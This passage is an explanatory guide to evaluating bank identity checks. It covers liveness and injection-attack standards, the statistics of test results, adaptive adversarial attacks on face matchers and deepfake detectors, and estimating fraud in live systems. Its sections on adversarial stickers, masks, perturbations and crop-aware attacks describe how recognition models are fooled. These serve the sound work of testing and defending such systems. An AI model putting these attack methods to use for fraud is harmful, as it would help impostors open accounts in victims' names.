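Account recovery needs particular care because the account may already hold money. If a bank requires a live selfie and a passport chip to open an account, but resets the login for anyone who knows the customer's date of birth and can read her email, the stronger checks protect only the account opening. The bank has better evidence about existing customers than new ones. It can compare a new selfie with the original passport portrait, check whether the request comes from a known device, and send a warning to the old phone number and email address. It can also hold large payments for two days after a reset.

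Staff need the same rules as the software. A customer with a broken camera will ask to switch channels, just as a fraudster might. If the support desk can waive a check for callers who sound desperate, attackers will learn to imitate them, but if it can never waive one, some honest customers will lose access to their money. A branch visit solves the problem for people who live near a branch, and an online bank could pay a post office or notary to check documents in person. In-person checks are slower and cost more per customer, so the bank has a reason to keep its BPCER low.

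## Laboratory tests and certification

A bank that buys a liveness check seldom has its own masks and trained attackers to test it, so it relies on a laboratory's report, which often gives an attack error rate of zero. How much the bank can infer from that result depends on which attacks the laboratory tried, how many different fakes it made and how skilled its testers were.

### How a laboratory tests a liveness check

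Laboratories generally follow ISO/IEC 30107-3, an international standard whose current edition is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023). It covers only attacks in front of the camera. A test goes roughly like this:

1. The laboratory chooses the attack types. A type is a group of fakes made in the same way, such as paper prints or silicone masks.
2. It makes several fakes of each type, using different people's faces, and experiments to find out which versions work best.
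3. Testers present each fake to the liveness check a number of times and record the results.
4. Volunteers use the check as ordinary customers would.
5. The laboratory reports the APCER for each attack type and the BPCER for the volunteers.

The standard sets out how to measure and report these rates, but it sets no pass mark. Certification schemes and laboratories set their own pass marks and add labels such as "Level 2". In the standard itself, the level of evaluation is how much of the product the laboratory tests: the liveness check alone, the check together with its camera, or the full system including the matcher.

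ISO/IEC gives an example of why each attack type needs its own rate. Two systems face ten types of attack. One detects every attack of nine types and none of the tenth, so its average detection rate is 90 percent. The other detects 85 percent of the attacks of each type. The first system is less secure despite its higher average, because an attacker who discovers the tenth type will get in every time. It would be the better choice only if something else prevented attackers from using that type.

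An average error rate also depends on how the laboratory defines attack types. If a check catches every paper print and misses every silicone mask, a test with one type of each gives an average error of 50 percent. If the laboratory divides the prints into nine types by paper and printer, the same check's average error falls to 10 percent.

Even the rate for a single attack type is less stable than a matcher's error rate. A matcher's false match rate should change little when a laboratory tests it on another large group of similar people. No laboratory can assemble a representative sample of attacks, because attackers keep inventing new ones. For fingerprints, ISO/IEC estimates that known materials alone could produce tens of thousands of attack types, and that a proper statistical analysis would take hundreds of thousands of attempts. The results still would not apply to a new set of materials.

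A more experienced tester may get a much higher success rate with the same kind of mask, so ISO/IEC warns that different laboratories may not reproduce each other's figures. Small changes to a product's hardware or software can also make earlier measurements useless, so a bank should check that the report covers the version it is buying.

### Attacks that pass both the liveness check and the matcher

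A mask that passes the liveness check but looks nothing like the victim won't get an impostor into the victim's account. Full-system tests therefore use the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), which counts an attack as successful only if the system accepts it as live and also matches it to the victim:

IAPAR = (attacks accepted by both the liveness check and the matcher) / (all impostor attacks of that type)

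The laboratory has to run both checks on the same attempts. Multiplying their separate error rates could understate the IAPAR, because the masks that look most alive may also be the best likenesses.

A system can achieve an IAPAR of zero by refusing everyone. The 2023 edition of the standard added a measure that exposes this, the relative impostor attack presentation accept rate (RIAPAR). According to the liveness vendor ID R&D, laboratories must now report it, and it is a simple sum:

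RIAPAR = IAPAR + share of genuine users refused

A system that refuses everyone has a RIAPAR of 100 percent, but lower scores are harder to interpret because the sum gives both errors the same weight. In the earlier example of 99,000 honest applicants and 1,000 attackers, a system with an IAPAR of 1 percent that refuses 6 percent of honest applicants would admit 10 attackers and turn away 5,940 honest applicants. A system with the two rates reversed would admit 60 attackers and turn away 990 honest applicants. Both have a RIAPAR of 7 percent, so a bank needs to see the two rates separately.

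### What a result of zero proves

As in the earlier formula for repeated tries, n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance that one succeeds. The highest p that is still reasonably compatible with such a result is the one for which this chance is 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Statisticians call this value of p a 95 percent upper bound.

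| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a laboratory makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate is probably below 1 percent. This bound applies only to the kinds of attack the laboratory tried, made by people about as skilled as its testers. If the 300 attempts were 30 each of ten attack types, the bound for any one type is about 10 percent.

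The attempts also have to be independent, and repeated attempts with the same mask are not. Suppose 5 percent of the masks made by a certain method fool a liveness check every time, and the rest never do. A laboratory that makes one mask and presents it 300 times has a 95 percent chance of seeing no successes, and might then report a success rate below 1 percent when the true rate is 5 percent. The next table shows how the chance of seeing no successes in 300 attempts depends on the number of masks.

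| Different masks | Attempts per mask | Chance of seeing no successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 95% |
| 10 | 30 | 60% |
| 60 | 5 | 5% |

In this example only the number of masks matters. Real masks are less consistent, since the angle and the lighting change from one attempt to the next, so repetition does add some information. A rough correction divides the number of attempts by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

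where m is the number of attempts per mask and ρ is the correlation between attempts with the same mask, from 0 for none to 1 for identical results. With ten masks, 30 attempts each and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 attempts are worth about 19 independent ones, and the upper bound is roughly 15 percent.

The same problem arises when one tester wears all the masks, or when all the masks depict the same victim. A useful report therefore includes the number of fakes and people as well as the number of attempts.

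### Testing for injection attacks

A liveness certificate doesn't cover injected video. The European specification for detecting it is CEN/TS 18099, and the current edition is CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), published that November. National standards bodies publish the same text under their own dates. The German version is DIN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), and SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026) is apparently the Swedish one. A certificate that cites "18099:2025" therefore probably refers to a national copy and not a revision. CEN initially limited the specification's validity to three years, and its members are due to comment on its future after two, in late 2026.

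*Biometric data injection attack detection* uses Carta's distinction between the method of injection and the content injected, and counts each combination of the two as one attack type. Face swaps made with the same software, for example, are one kind of content. The specification recommends defences against both the method and the content, so that an attacker has to find a way to inject content and also produce a convincing fake.

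Before testing starts, the laboratory and the developer need a document called the security target, which describes the product, the attacks it should withstand and its defences. Either side may write it. The laboratory has to confirm that it covers all existing threats, because a developer might prefer to leave out an inconvenient one.

The most detailed public account of how such a test works is a draft of the international standard that will build on the European one, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometrics — Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), also known as ISO/IEC 25456. It has three levels:

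| Level | Kinds of false content | Injection methods | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | None | Developer's own declaration, or 2–3 days at a laboratory |
| Substantial | At least 10 | At least 2 | 25 days |
| High | At least 15 | At least 3 | At least 30 days |

A product can be certified at the basic level without any test attacks. At the other levels, the working time includes writing the security target, making the fakes and writing the report. This leaves a laboratory far fewer than 25 days for attacks, while a criminal group can spend months attacking a single bank.

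The draft appears stricter than its European predecessor. In a January 2024 draft of the European specification, CEN allowed the same number of days but required only ten attack types and two injection methods at both upper levels. Since each attack type combines one kind of content with one injection method, five kinds of content injected by two methods would have been enough.

### How laboratories score an attack

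A laboratory with enough time and money could probably defeat any product, so the test has to account for how difficult the attack was. ISO/IEC's draft awards points for seven kinds of difficulty, scoring each once for making the attack work the first time and again for repeating it under realistic conditions. The example below applies the draft's points to an invented attack.

| Difficulty | First success | Repeating it |
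|---|---|---|
| Time | Under 25 days: 6 | Under 7 days: 6 |
| Expertise | Specialists in several fields: 7 | One expert: 4 |
| Inside knowledge of the product | Restricted documents: 2 | None: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 2 | Specialised: 4 |
| Access to the product | Moderately difficult: 2 | Moderately difficult: 2 |
| Access to the victim's face | Photos from the web: 0 | Photos from the web: 0 |
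| Human supervision | None: 0 | None: 0 |
| Total | 19 | 16 |

The attack scores 35 points. The draft rates attacks with 10 to 19 points as basic, 20 to 29 as enhanced basic, 30 to 39 as substantial, and 40 or more as high. A product fails if the laboratory successfully carries out an attack, repeats it at least once, and rates it at or below the level of the evaluation. This attack would therefore make a product fail an evaluation at the substantial level.

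If a member of staff watches each session remotely, that adds two points for the first success and three for repeating it, which raises the total to 40. If the attack still works, the same product passes at the substantial level, and the draft treats the attack as a residual risk.

The score can also fall over time. If someone sells a tool that lets a moderately skilled person do the work of those specialists, the points for expertise drop from 11 to 4 and the total from 40 to 33. The product would then fail a new test, although neither the product nor the attack has changed. The Android toolkit that Cybernews found is the kind of tool that lowers scores. In *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a sponsored article in Biometric Update, David Yambay of the testing laboratory iBeta presents it as an advantage that the scoring adapts as technology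 improves. The scoring does adapt, but a certificate issued earlier still reflects the old score.

### What a pass at an injection test leaves open

The draft doesn't require laboratories to calculate an APCER for injection attacks. Experts look for a weakness, and two successes with the same attack are enough to establish one. Carta calls the approach deterministic and adds that no system is invulnerable. The 3/n rule doesn't apply to a pass, because the testers choose their attempts and learn from each failure. Such a search may find a weakness that hundreds of routine attempts would miss, but a bank can't use it to estimate what share of attacks will get through.

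A pass may also mean that nobody tested how the product handles fake content. If the laboratory can't get any injection method to work in the allotted time, the draft allows it to skip making the fake content. The test then shows that the product can keep injected video out, but not that it could recognise a face swap if someone found another way in. A bank should ask its vendor whether the laboratory tested both.

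Yambay says that iBeta doesn't test a product's injection defences separately, and that an attack counts as stopped whichever part of the system stops it. This suits a bank that buys the whole system, but is less useful to one that buys only the injection detector and connects it to other software.

The draft also requires at least 300 transactions by genuine users, because a product that rejected everyone would defeat every attack. The error rate for these users must agree with the one in the security target, and the draft recommends a maximum of 15 percent, which is generous. A product that wrongly flagged 45 of the 300 transactions would meet this limit, but at the bank in the earlier example it would flag about 14,850 of the 99,000 honest applicants. Verigram's camera detector would also meet the limit at its loosest setting.

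Three hundred transactions don't give a precise error rate either. If they come from 300 different people, 45 errors are compatible with a true rate between about 11 and 20 percent. If a few volunteers make many transactions each, the range is wider, as with repeated attempts using one mask. The draft asks for results by volunteer, which lets readers check this.

### The planned international standard

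ISO/IEC lists the injection standard as a working draft whose comment period has closed, so the numbers above may change. iBeta expects publication in 2027. Yambay says much of the standard will match the European specification, but that it will be more comprehensive and many details are still under discussion.

At present, two laboratories can each choose two injection methods and issue certificates for the same level without having tried any of the same attacks. In July 2026, Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reported that members of the European Association for Biometrics were discussing a minimum, internationally recognised list of methods. A shared list would make laboratories' results easier to compare.

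But vendors would also know exactly what to prepare for, and a product could pass by recognising the listed tools. The April 2025 draft limits this risk by requiring laboratories to include some methods and content that the security target doesn't list. A minimum list would need a similar rule.

Another proposal, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric deepfake attack detection*, would set out how to test and report deepfake detection in biometric systems. It could partly fill the gap left by injection tests that end before reaching the false content.

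### What independent tests have found

NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE)* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) is the largest public comparison of liveness software. It tested 82 prototype algorithms from 45 developers on archived photos and videos that the developers had not seen. It reported results separately for five types of impersonation attack and nine types of attack in which people try to avoid being recognised.

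Accuracy varied widely between algorithms and between attack types. Several developers' algorithms detected printed photos, replayed videos and flexible silicone masks well, but every algorithm had high error rates on some other types. Combining several algorithms improved the results, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation*.

Developers could have prepared for the NIST test because descriptions of all the attacks were public, but their algorithms were at a disadvantage because they had only ordinary images to work with. NIST did not test checks that use infrared light or depth sensors, flash light from the screen or ask the user to move. The results are also three years old. They remain the best independent evidence on software that analyses a plain selfie, but a bank can't use them to rank the products it might buy today.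 The US Department of Homeland Security also tested remote identity products in its Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration, including checks that require the user to do something.

Vendors tend to quote the parts of a test in which they did best. In Biometric Update's *ID R&D claims leadership among extremely accurate leaders in NIST PAD test*, ID R&D reports an APCER near zero for printed photos and replays. In Biometric Update's *Alice gets high scores for PAD face biometric ID verification*, the company Alice says that only three algorithms, including its own, kept false alarms below 5 percent in the test with realistic silicone masks. This fits NIST's statement that several developers detected such masks well, but it is less reassuring because 82 algorithms took part in the evaluation.

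Vendors' accounts of tests they commissioned need more caution. Biometric Update's *FaceTec reveals success in advanced biometric PAD IAD tests by BixeLab Ingenium* reports that the liveness vendor FaceTec announced a 0 percent APCER in every category, including 48 injection attacks on Android, iPhone and web versions. If these were 48 independent attempts, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 6 percent, or about 17 percent for each platform if the attempts were divided equally among the three. The evidence is stronger if each of the 48 was a different attack that the testers tried many times, but a bank would need the full report to know whether that was the case.

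The announcement describes the injection test as "Level 5". The European specification has only three levels, so the label must come from another scheme, and a higher number doesn't necessarily mean a harder test.

### What the rules require

Whether a provider needs any of these tests depends on the country and the service. In Europe the most specific document is ETSI TS 119 461, a European telecommunications standards institute document covering identity checks for companies that issue electronic certificates, like the one targeted in Murcia. Carta said in April 2025 that a revision should make testing under CEN/TS 18099 mandatory. Biometric Update reported in July 2026 that the ETSI document already requires testing and documented evidence for injection attacks, whereas iBeta says Europe is still moving towards a mandatory date. Both may be right if the requirement exists but its deadline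 has not arrived. A provider would need to check which version its auditor applies.

France's cybersecurity agency had already introduced a broader certification scheme for remote identity checks in 2021. Carta says that it requires penetration tests for presentation attacks, injection attacks and document fraud. Neither ISO/IEC 30107-3 nor the injection specifications cover forged documents, so a product can hold both kinds of certificate without having been tested on false passports.

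In the United States, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* apply to federal agencies' online services, and other organisations often follow them voluntarily. Besides the controls against injection described earlier, they require liveness detection when a provider compares faces remotely, and a false match rate of no more than 1 in 10,000. By the 3/n rule, showing that a matcher meets this limit takes 30,000 independent comparisons of strangers without a single false match. Testers can easily run that many comparisons with a collection of photographs, but they cannot run that many liveness tests with handmade masks, which helps explain why requirements for matchers can be so much stricter than those for liveness checks.

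The FIDO Alliance, an industry association, runs a voluntary certification programme for products that compare a selfie with an identity document. Accredited laboratories test the matcher and the liveness check, and compare results across demographic groups. A certificate that covers both is more useful to a bank than separate certificates from different laboratories, because it applies to the combination the bank will use.

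Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their developers must take measures against manipulated training data and against adversarial examples, which the Act mentions by name. The Act sets no error rates and leaves the details to technical standards.

These duties don't apply to most selfie checks. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes remote biometric identification, but it excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. The exclusion covers one-to-one verification, such as comparing an applicant's selfie with her passport portrait, but not searching for her face among a million other customers. Even such a search might not count as remote identification, because the Act defines that as taking place without the person's active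 involvement, and a bank could argue that an applicant who submits a selfie is actively involved. So although the Act names adversarial examples, it doesn't oblige a bank to protect an ordinary selfie check against them.

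## Testing against attackers who adapt, and measuring live systems

A fixed collection of attacks goes out of date quickly. Developers adjust their products to stop everything in it, while attackers keep whatever gets through and drop the rest. A laboratory that replays the same collection every year will see improving results, even if real attackers succeed as often as before. The Thales benchmark has a similar limit, because Serrano and colleagues made all their test images against undefended detectors.

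An adaptive attack has to come after the developers have completely specified the defence, according to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). If the developers then change the defence, someone has to attack the new version. It is difficult to tell whether an attack was strong enough to be a good test, because a weak attack and a strong defence both produce a low success rate.

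### Thirteen defences attacked again

In the best-known demonstration, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen defences that leading machine-learning conferences had recently accepted, and reduced the accuracy of every one to substantially below its claimed level. Most did no better than an undefended model. Nearly all the developers had tested their defences with their own adaptive attacks, which almost nobody did in 2017, but those attacks were too weak.

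One of the defences detected adversarial examples by adding random noise to an image and measuring how much the model's scores changed. Its developers reported a detection rate of 71.4 percent. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that standard attacks leave the model either unusually confident or close to switching to a different answer, and that the detector was detecting these side effects. When they made adversarial examples whose scores resembled those of ordinary images, the detector caught 10 to 17 percent of them, and it caught none after they also allowed for the noise.

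Another defence looked sound at first. It combined a classifier with a separate detector for each class, and only the detector for the predicted class could reject an image. The developers tested it with an attack that wasted effort on detectors whose output didn't affect the result. A better-targeted attack cut the share of attacked images that the system handled correctly from 30 to 11 percent, with false alarms held at 5 percent.

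Some of the original tests showed signs that their attacks were too weak. In one, an attack designed for the defence did hardly better than an attack that ignored it, although knowing the defence should help. In another, the attack still failed on some images even when the testers allowed unreasonably large changes. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defence needs an attack designed for it.

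Many researchers test image models with AutoAttack, a ready-made suite of four attacks that checks whether each has run long enough, as *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) explains. But *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) points out that such suites greatly overestimate defences that add a dummy class to the model's possible answers. The attack searches for any wrong answer and finds the dummy, which does the defender no harm. A tester would make the same mistake with a bank's system by counting every selfie that the attack moved from "accept" to "human review".

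Even old attacks can defeat deepfake detectors. *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors* (2026) describes a test of seven published detectors against known attacks that their developers had not tried. The researchers first reproduced each detector's published results to make sure they were running it properly. One detector performed best, and the others did very badly, some no better than guessing.

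*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks break them. It lists adversarial training among the few defences that withstand such attacks, although this training reduces accuracy.

### An adaptive test, step by step

For an identity check, an adaptive test could go like this:

1. State the attacker's goal, such as opening an account in a particular victim's name.
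2. State what the attacker knows about the system, how many attempts he gets and what he learns from each refusal.
3. Set the thresholds using genuine users, record the BPCER, and make no further changes to the system.
4. Build an attack on the whole system, and count an attempt as a success only if it passes every check.
5. Increase the effort until the success rate stops rising.
6. Report the success rate for each type of attack, along with the BPCER.

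The number of attempts matters even for an attacker with no skill. One of the thirteen defences used so much internal randomness that it misclassified unaltered images 5 to 10 percent of the time. Anyone could defeat it by repeatedly submitting the same image.

The fifth step helps distinguish a strong defence from a weak attack. Suppose an attack succeeds with 4 percent of selfies after ten rounds of improvement, 15 percent after 100 and 31 percent after 1,000. The testers should continue, because the rate is still climbing. If another 9,000 rounds raise it only to 32 percent, this attack has nearly reached its limit, though a different one might do better. Testers can also remove the limit on pixel changes. An attacker could then turn his selfie into the victim's photograph, so nearly every attack on the matcher should succeed, and if many still fail, something is wrong with the attack.

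When testers try several attacks, they should count the images on which at least one attack succeeds. If one attack succeeds with selfies 1 to 30 out of 100 and another with selfies 21 to 50, each has a success rate of 30 percent, but an attacker who can use both has a success rate of 50 percent.

Results have to include the BPCER because a developer can make any detector look stronger by lowering its threshold. A public competition in 2025 provided an example.

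### The 2025 face recognition challenge

*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*, by Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, reports on a competition held at the International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB). In the detection track, teams had to tell clean face images from attacked ones. In the resilience track, they had to build a matcher that kept working under attack. The organisers supplied images from two public collections, CelebA and LFW, along with attacked versions made with ten methods.

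The final test used a private set of good-quality portraits, similar to visa photographs, and four attack methods. Two of the methods computed faint perturbations, and one of these was also among the ten training methods. The other two corrupted pixel values directly or laid a grid of black lines over the face.

The organisers ranked the detectors on each of APCER, BPCER, AUC and the F1 score, which also combines both kinds of error. The detector with the lowest sum of the four ranks won.

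| Detector | APCER | BPCER | AUC | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioLab-0 | 0.19% | 3.47% | 99.95% | 7 |
| BioLab-1 | 0.16% | 16.98% | 99.92% | 12 |
| Team-Roma | 8.73% | 0.43% | 98.88% | 12 |
| Polish Samurai | 0.49% | 15.21% | 99.67% | 13 |
| SaeidUCC | 100% | 0% | 46.61% | 16 |

The two BioLab entries are versions of the same network with different training times and thresholds. BioLab-1 has the lower APCER, but with 1,000 attackers and 99,000 honest applicants, it would stop only 0.3 more attackers than BioLab-0 on average and flag over 13,000 more honest people. The entry ranked last overall had the best BPCER because it flagged nothing.

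Team-Roma had the opposite problem to BioLab-1. It flagged very few clean images, but its AUC fell to 77.3 percent on the black grid. The grid is a fair test of how a detector handles unfamiliar images, but it matters less for bank fraud, because black lines make a face harder to recognise and an impostor wants to be recognised as someone else.

In the resilience track, the organisers multiplied two shares:

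robustness score = (1 − equal error rate) × (1 − attack success rate)

Team-Roma won with a score of 0.51, based on an equal error rate of 25.9 percent and an attack success rate of 30.8 percent. The team blurred each image slightly before passing it to an ordinary matcher. The two kinds of computed perturbation succeeded at impersonation 6.1 and 19.8 percent of the time.

An adversarially trained matcher came last with 0.24, but that is weak evidence against adversarial training because the matcher's equal error rate was already 39.2 percent on clean images. Perturbations computed to stop it recognising someone succeeded about 41 percent of the time, so most of those successes were probably errors it would have made anyway.

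None of the attacks was adaptive, because the organisers computed the perturbations on a substitute matcher and never adjusted them to the entries. Attackers can also easily anticipate blurring, and at least one published attack already allows for it. The competition shows which entries coped best with these four methods, but the ranking could change if the attackers knew how each entry worked.

### How cropping changes the result

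In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) used that published attack, LowKey, and two others to test a step that most researchers ignore. Before a selfie reaches the matcher, software finds the face, crops the picture around it and resizes it. The researchers kept the matcher the same and changed only this preparation, using 3,000 photographs of 300 celebrities, seven programs for finding faces and four methods of resizing.

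Attacks succeeded 99 to 100 percent of the time when the attacker and the system used the same face-detection program, but as little as 22 percent of the time when they used different ones. The choice of resizing method made almost no difference. A perturbation computed for one crop evidently works less well when the crop's edges shift.

A bank that saw only the 22 percent figure might credit its matcher for protection that would come mostly from a mismatch an attacker could remove. Croft and colleagues adapted the attacks by computing each perturbation for several crops at once. For one pairing of face-finding programs, this raised LowKey's success rate from 66 to 90 percent.

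The attacks in this study were meant to stop a matcher from recognising someone. Doing so protects people's privacy online but could help a fraudster avoid a duplicate-face search. The matcher's threshold allowed 5 percent false matches, far more than a bank would accept. A stricter threshold makes it easier to avoid recognition and harder to impersonate someone, so the figures don't predict how often an impostor would get through.

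### Knowing the data and knowing the model

"Black-box" can mean several things, and a test result is hard to interpret unless the tester specifies which. *FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) separates two things an attacker might know: the matcher's training images and its architecture (the design of the network). An attacker who lacks either one has to build a substitute model with other images or other architectures.

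The tested matchers choose among 100 known people, with one test photo of each. The attacker wanted to be misidentified as anyone else. The stickers and glasses in the table are digital edits that someone could also print and wear.

| Matcher and attack | Knows neither | Knows only the training data | Knows only the architecture | Knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, stickers | 1% | 1% | 92% | 100% |
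| VGGFace, patterned glasses | 23% | 28% | 70% | 99% |
| ArcFace101, stickers | 4% | 4% | 8% | 95% |
| ArcFace50, faint changes everywhere | 87% | 90% | 81% | 99% |

The same stickers fooled FaceNet 1 percent or 100 percent of the time, depending on what the attacker knew. Knowing the architecture usually helped the attacker much more than knowing the training data, but the last row is an exception.

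These results may somewhat exaggerate the importance of architecture. Tong and colleagues built each of these matchers from a public one. If they built the substitutes in the same way, an attacker who knew the architecture also had the matcher's starting parameters. That is still a realistic danger for a vendor who adapts a public model, because an attacker can download the same model.

They also tested a defence that trains a matcher on faces partly covered by adversarial rectangles. Its developers had designed it to resist patterned glasses. After this training, patterned face masks still succeeded more than 70 percent of the time against four of the five matchers, a weakness that testing with glasses alone would not have revealed.

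### Success rates, reductions and costs

Suppose testers have carried out an adaptive test and want to summarise the result in one number. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. The relative reduction compares it with the rate before the defence:

relative reduction = (rate before − rate after) / rate before

The third measure is what a success costs the attacker. If each attempt costs c and succeeds independently with probability p, he needs 1/p attempts on average, so

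average cost per success = c / p

These measures can rank defences quite differently. In this invented example, each defence protects a different system, and an attempt initially costs €2:

| Defence | Success rate before | Success rate after | Relative reduction | Attempts per success | Cost per attempt after | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened matcher | 80% | 8% | 90% | 12.5 | €2 | €25 |
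| Better liveness check | 4% | 2% | 50% | 50 | €2 | €100 |
| One attempt per phone | 10% | 10% | 0% | 10 | €50 | €500 |

The hardened matcher has by far the largest relative reduction in the success rate, but it leaves fraud cheapest because the original system was so weak. The limit on phones makes fraud most expensive without changing the success rate. An attacker who earns €300 from each account would give up on the system with the phone limit and continue against the other two.

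Averages hide differences between attackers, though. If a few masks always work and the rest never do, an attacker who finds a good one can keep using it with little extra effort. Tong and colleagues measured something similar by making one pattern for 20 people to share. Against ArcFace101, individually designed stickers worked for 93 percent of faces and individually designed masks for 99 percent. When 20 people shared a pattern, the stickers worked for none of them and the masks for 67 percent, so masks take much less work to use on a large scale.

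The cost of preparing an attack also matters. A €10,000 tool adds €1,000 to the cost of each account for someone who opens ten, but only €10 for a gang that opens 1,000, so making tools harder to build deters small-time fraudsters most. These estimates are rough, because prices on criminal markets change and nobody knows how much a gang values its own time. A bank should therefore look at the success rate as well.

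### Estimating what a live system misses

Testers know which of their images are attacks, but a bank running a live system does not. An attack that passes every check looks like a genuine customer. The bank can estimate how many attacks it misses by planting its own, auditing accepted users or counting fraud discovered later.

Planting attacks means sending test attacks through the ordinary application process without telling the staff who review cases. If 6 of 300 planted attacks succeed, the estimated success rate is 2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 4.3 percent. If the true rate were 0.7 percent, a test this size would produce six or more successes only about one time in 40, and if it were 4.3 percent, six or fewer would be equally rare. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, so reusing the same few fakes would widen the interval.

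The estimate is valid only for the kinds of attack that the bank planted. Suppose 200 were printed photos, none of which succeeded, and 100 were injected videos, six of which did. The success rate for videos is 6 percent, with an interval of about 2 to 13 percent. If real attacks are 86 percent presentation and 14 percent injection, as in Persona's data, and all presentation attacks succeed at the same rate as the photos, the overall rate is about 0.8 percent. The bank planted no masks, so the tests don't measure how often masks succeed.

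Small tests also can't reliably show whether a defence has improved. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the attack success rate from 2 to 1 percent, a bank would need about 2,300 planted attacks before the change and as many after it. A planted attack that uses an invented identity may fail because the identity is missing from an official register, which makes the image checks look better than they are. The bank also has to close the test accounts and keep the sessions out of its training data and shared fraud lists.

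Random audits can find kinds of attack that testers did not think to plant. The bank picks approved accounts at random and investigates each thoroughly, for example by asking the customer to visit a branch. Suppose it has approved 70,000 accounts, audits 1,000 and finds two fraudulent ones. That suggests 140 fraudulent accounts in total, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 17 to 500. If the checks also stopped 860 attackers, the best estimate is that 14 percent of attacks got through, though anything from 2 to 37 percent is plausible.

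A bank can get more out of its audits by concentrating on suspicious accounts. If it audits one in ten of the 7,000 accounts with the highest risk scores and finds 12 frauds, it can estimate that the group contains 120. But if it also audits 300 of the other 63,000 and finds none, then by the 3/n rule the fraud rate there could still be as high as 1 percent, or 630 accounts. The bank can't leave out this second group, because it contains most of the frauds that the risk scores miss. An audit also depends on the investigators' ability to recognise fraud, which is difficult when a person who lends out his identity can visit a branch and show his own passport.

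The third estimate uses fraud that the bank confirms later. It takes little extra work because the bank has to investigate these cases anyway, and the bank can correct for cases not yet confirmed. If 40 percent of past cases were confirmed within 90 days, a bank with 20 confirmed cases after 90 days can expect about 50 in all. This correction fails if fraudsters change their habits, for example by leaving accounts unused for six months.

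The bank also has to work out how each fraud happened, because blaming every confirmed fraud on its account-opening check would make that check look much worse than it is. A fraudster may take over an honest customer's account years after a correct identity check. According to Entrust, a company that sells identity checks, such takeovers made up 52 percent of banking fraud in its latest data, and new accounts made up 48 percent. Biometric Update reports that takeover cases filed in the shared database of Cifas, a British fraud-prevention body, rose 76 percent in 2024, while false applications rose 10 percent.

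The three estimates are more useful together. If planted attacks succeed 2 percent of the time but audits suggest that 14 percent of real attacks get through, and the intervals are narrow enough to rule out chance, criminals are probably using a method the testers haven't tried.

### What vendors' statistics measure

Vendors publish much larger numbers, but these mostly count attacks their products caught. In November 2026, Entrust announced that deepfake attacks had risen 165 percent in a year, to an average of one every three minutes. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters feed the right face into identity checks through virtual cameras* (2026) more accurately describes this as a rise in deepfake detections.

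Ignoring false alarms, the number of detections is the product of three things:

detected deepfakes = number of checks × share that are deepfakes × share of deepfakes detected

A change in any of them could produce a rise of 165 percent, as these invented figures show:

| | Checks | Deepfakes | Share detected | Detected | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 10 million | 4,000 | 30% | 1,200 | 2,800 |
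| This year, if attacks increased | 10 million | 10,600 | 30% | 3,180 | 7,420 |
| This year, if detection improved | 10 million | 4,000 | 79.5% | 3,180 | 820 |
| This year, if the vendor gained customers | 26.5 million | 10,600 | 30% | 3,180 | 7,420 |

The number of detections is the same in all three cases, but missed deepfakes fall by 71 percent if detection improved and more than double in the other two.

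Entrust says it adjusted its data for the mix of clients and industries, which should remove some of the effect of new customers but doesn't remove the effect of better detection. The company also warns that its data, which covers September 2025 to September 2026, might not always match the wider market.

Its regional figures are hard to reconcile with the total. According to Entrust, Europe accounted for 61 percent of deepfake attacks. The Business Times' *Deepfake attacks in Asia-Pacific more than double in 2026* (2026) reports growth of 462 percent in Europe, 2,200 percent in the Americas and 116 percent in Asia-Pacific. Even if every attack outside Europe had been in Asia-Pacific, where growth was slowest, these figures would imply a worldwide rise of about 246 percent. The adjustments or attacks outside the three regions might explain the gap.

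The figures are also inconsistent over time. Entrust (2025) reported a deepfake attempt every five minutes in 2024. FF News' *Entrust 2026 Identity Fraud Report Reveals Surging Attacks and Diversifying Tactics* gives a 58 percent rise in deepfaked selfies in 2025. Compounding that with the latest rise of 165 percent would give one attempt every 72 seconds, not one every three minutes. The reports probably count different things, since one growth figure covers only selfies and the other may include forged documents. A vendor's growth rates can't be reliably compounded until it publishes a series with constant definitions.

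Reclassification can also cause a large change in reported fraud. Entrust says that document fraud fell 19 percent overall while "sophisticated" document fraud rose 1,870 percent. Help Net Security reports that this middle grade of forgery made up nearly 39 percent of the total. If both figures refer to the same category, that category made up about 1.6 percent a year earlier. Forgers may have improved that quickly, but a change in how Entrust grades forgeries could also explain the increase.

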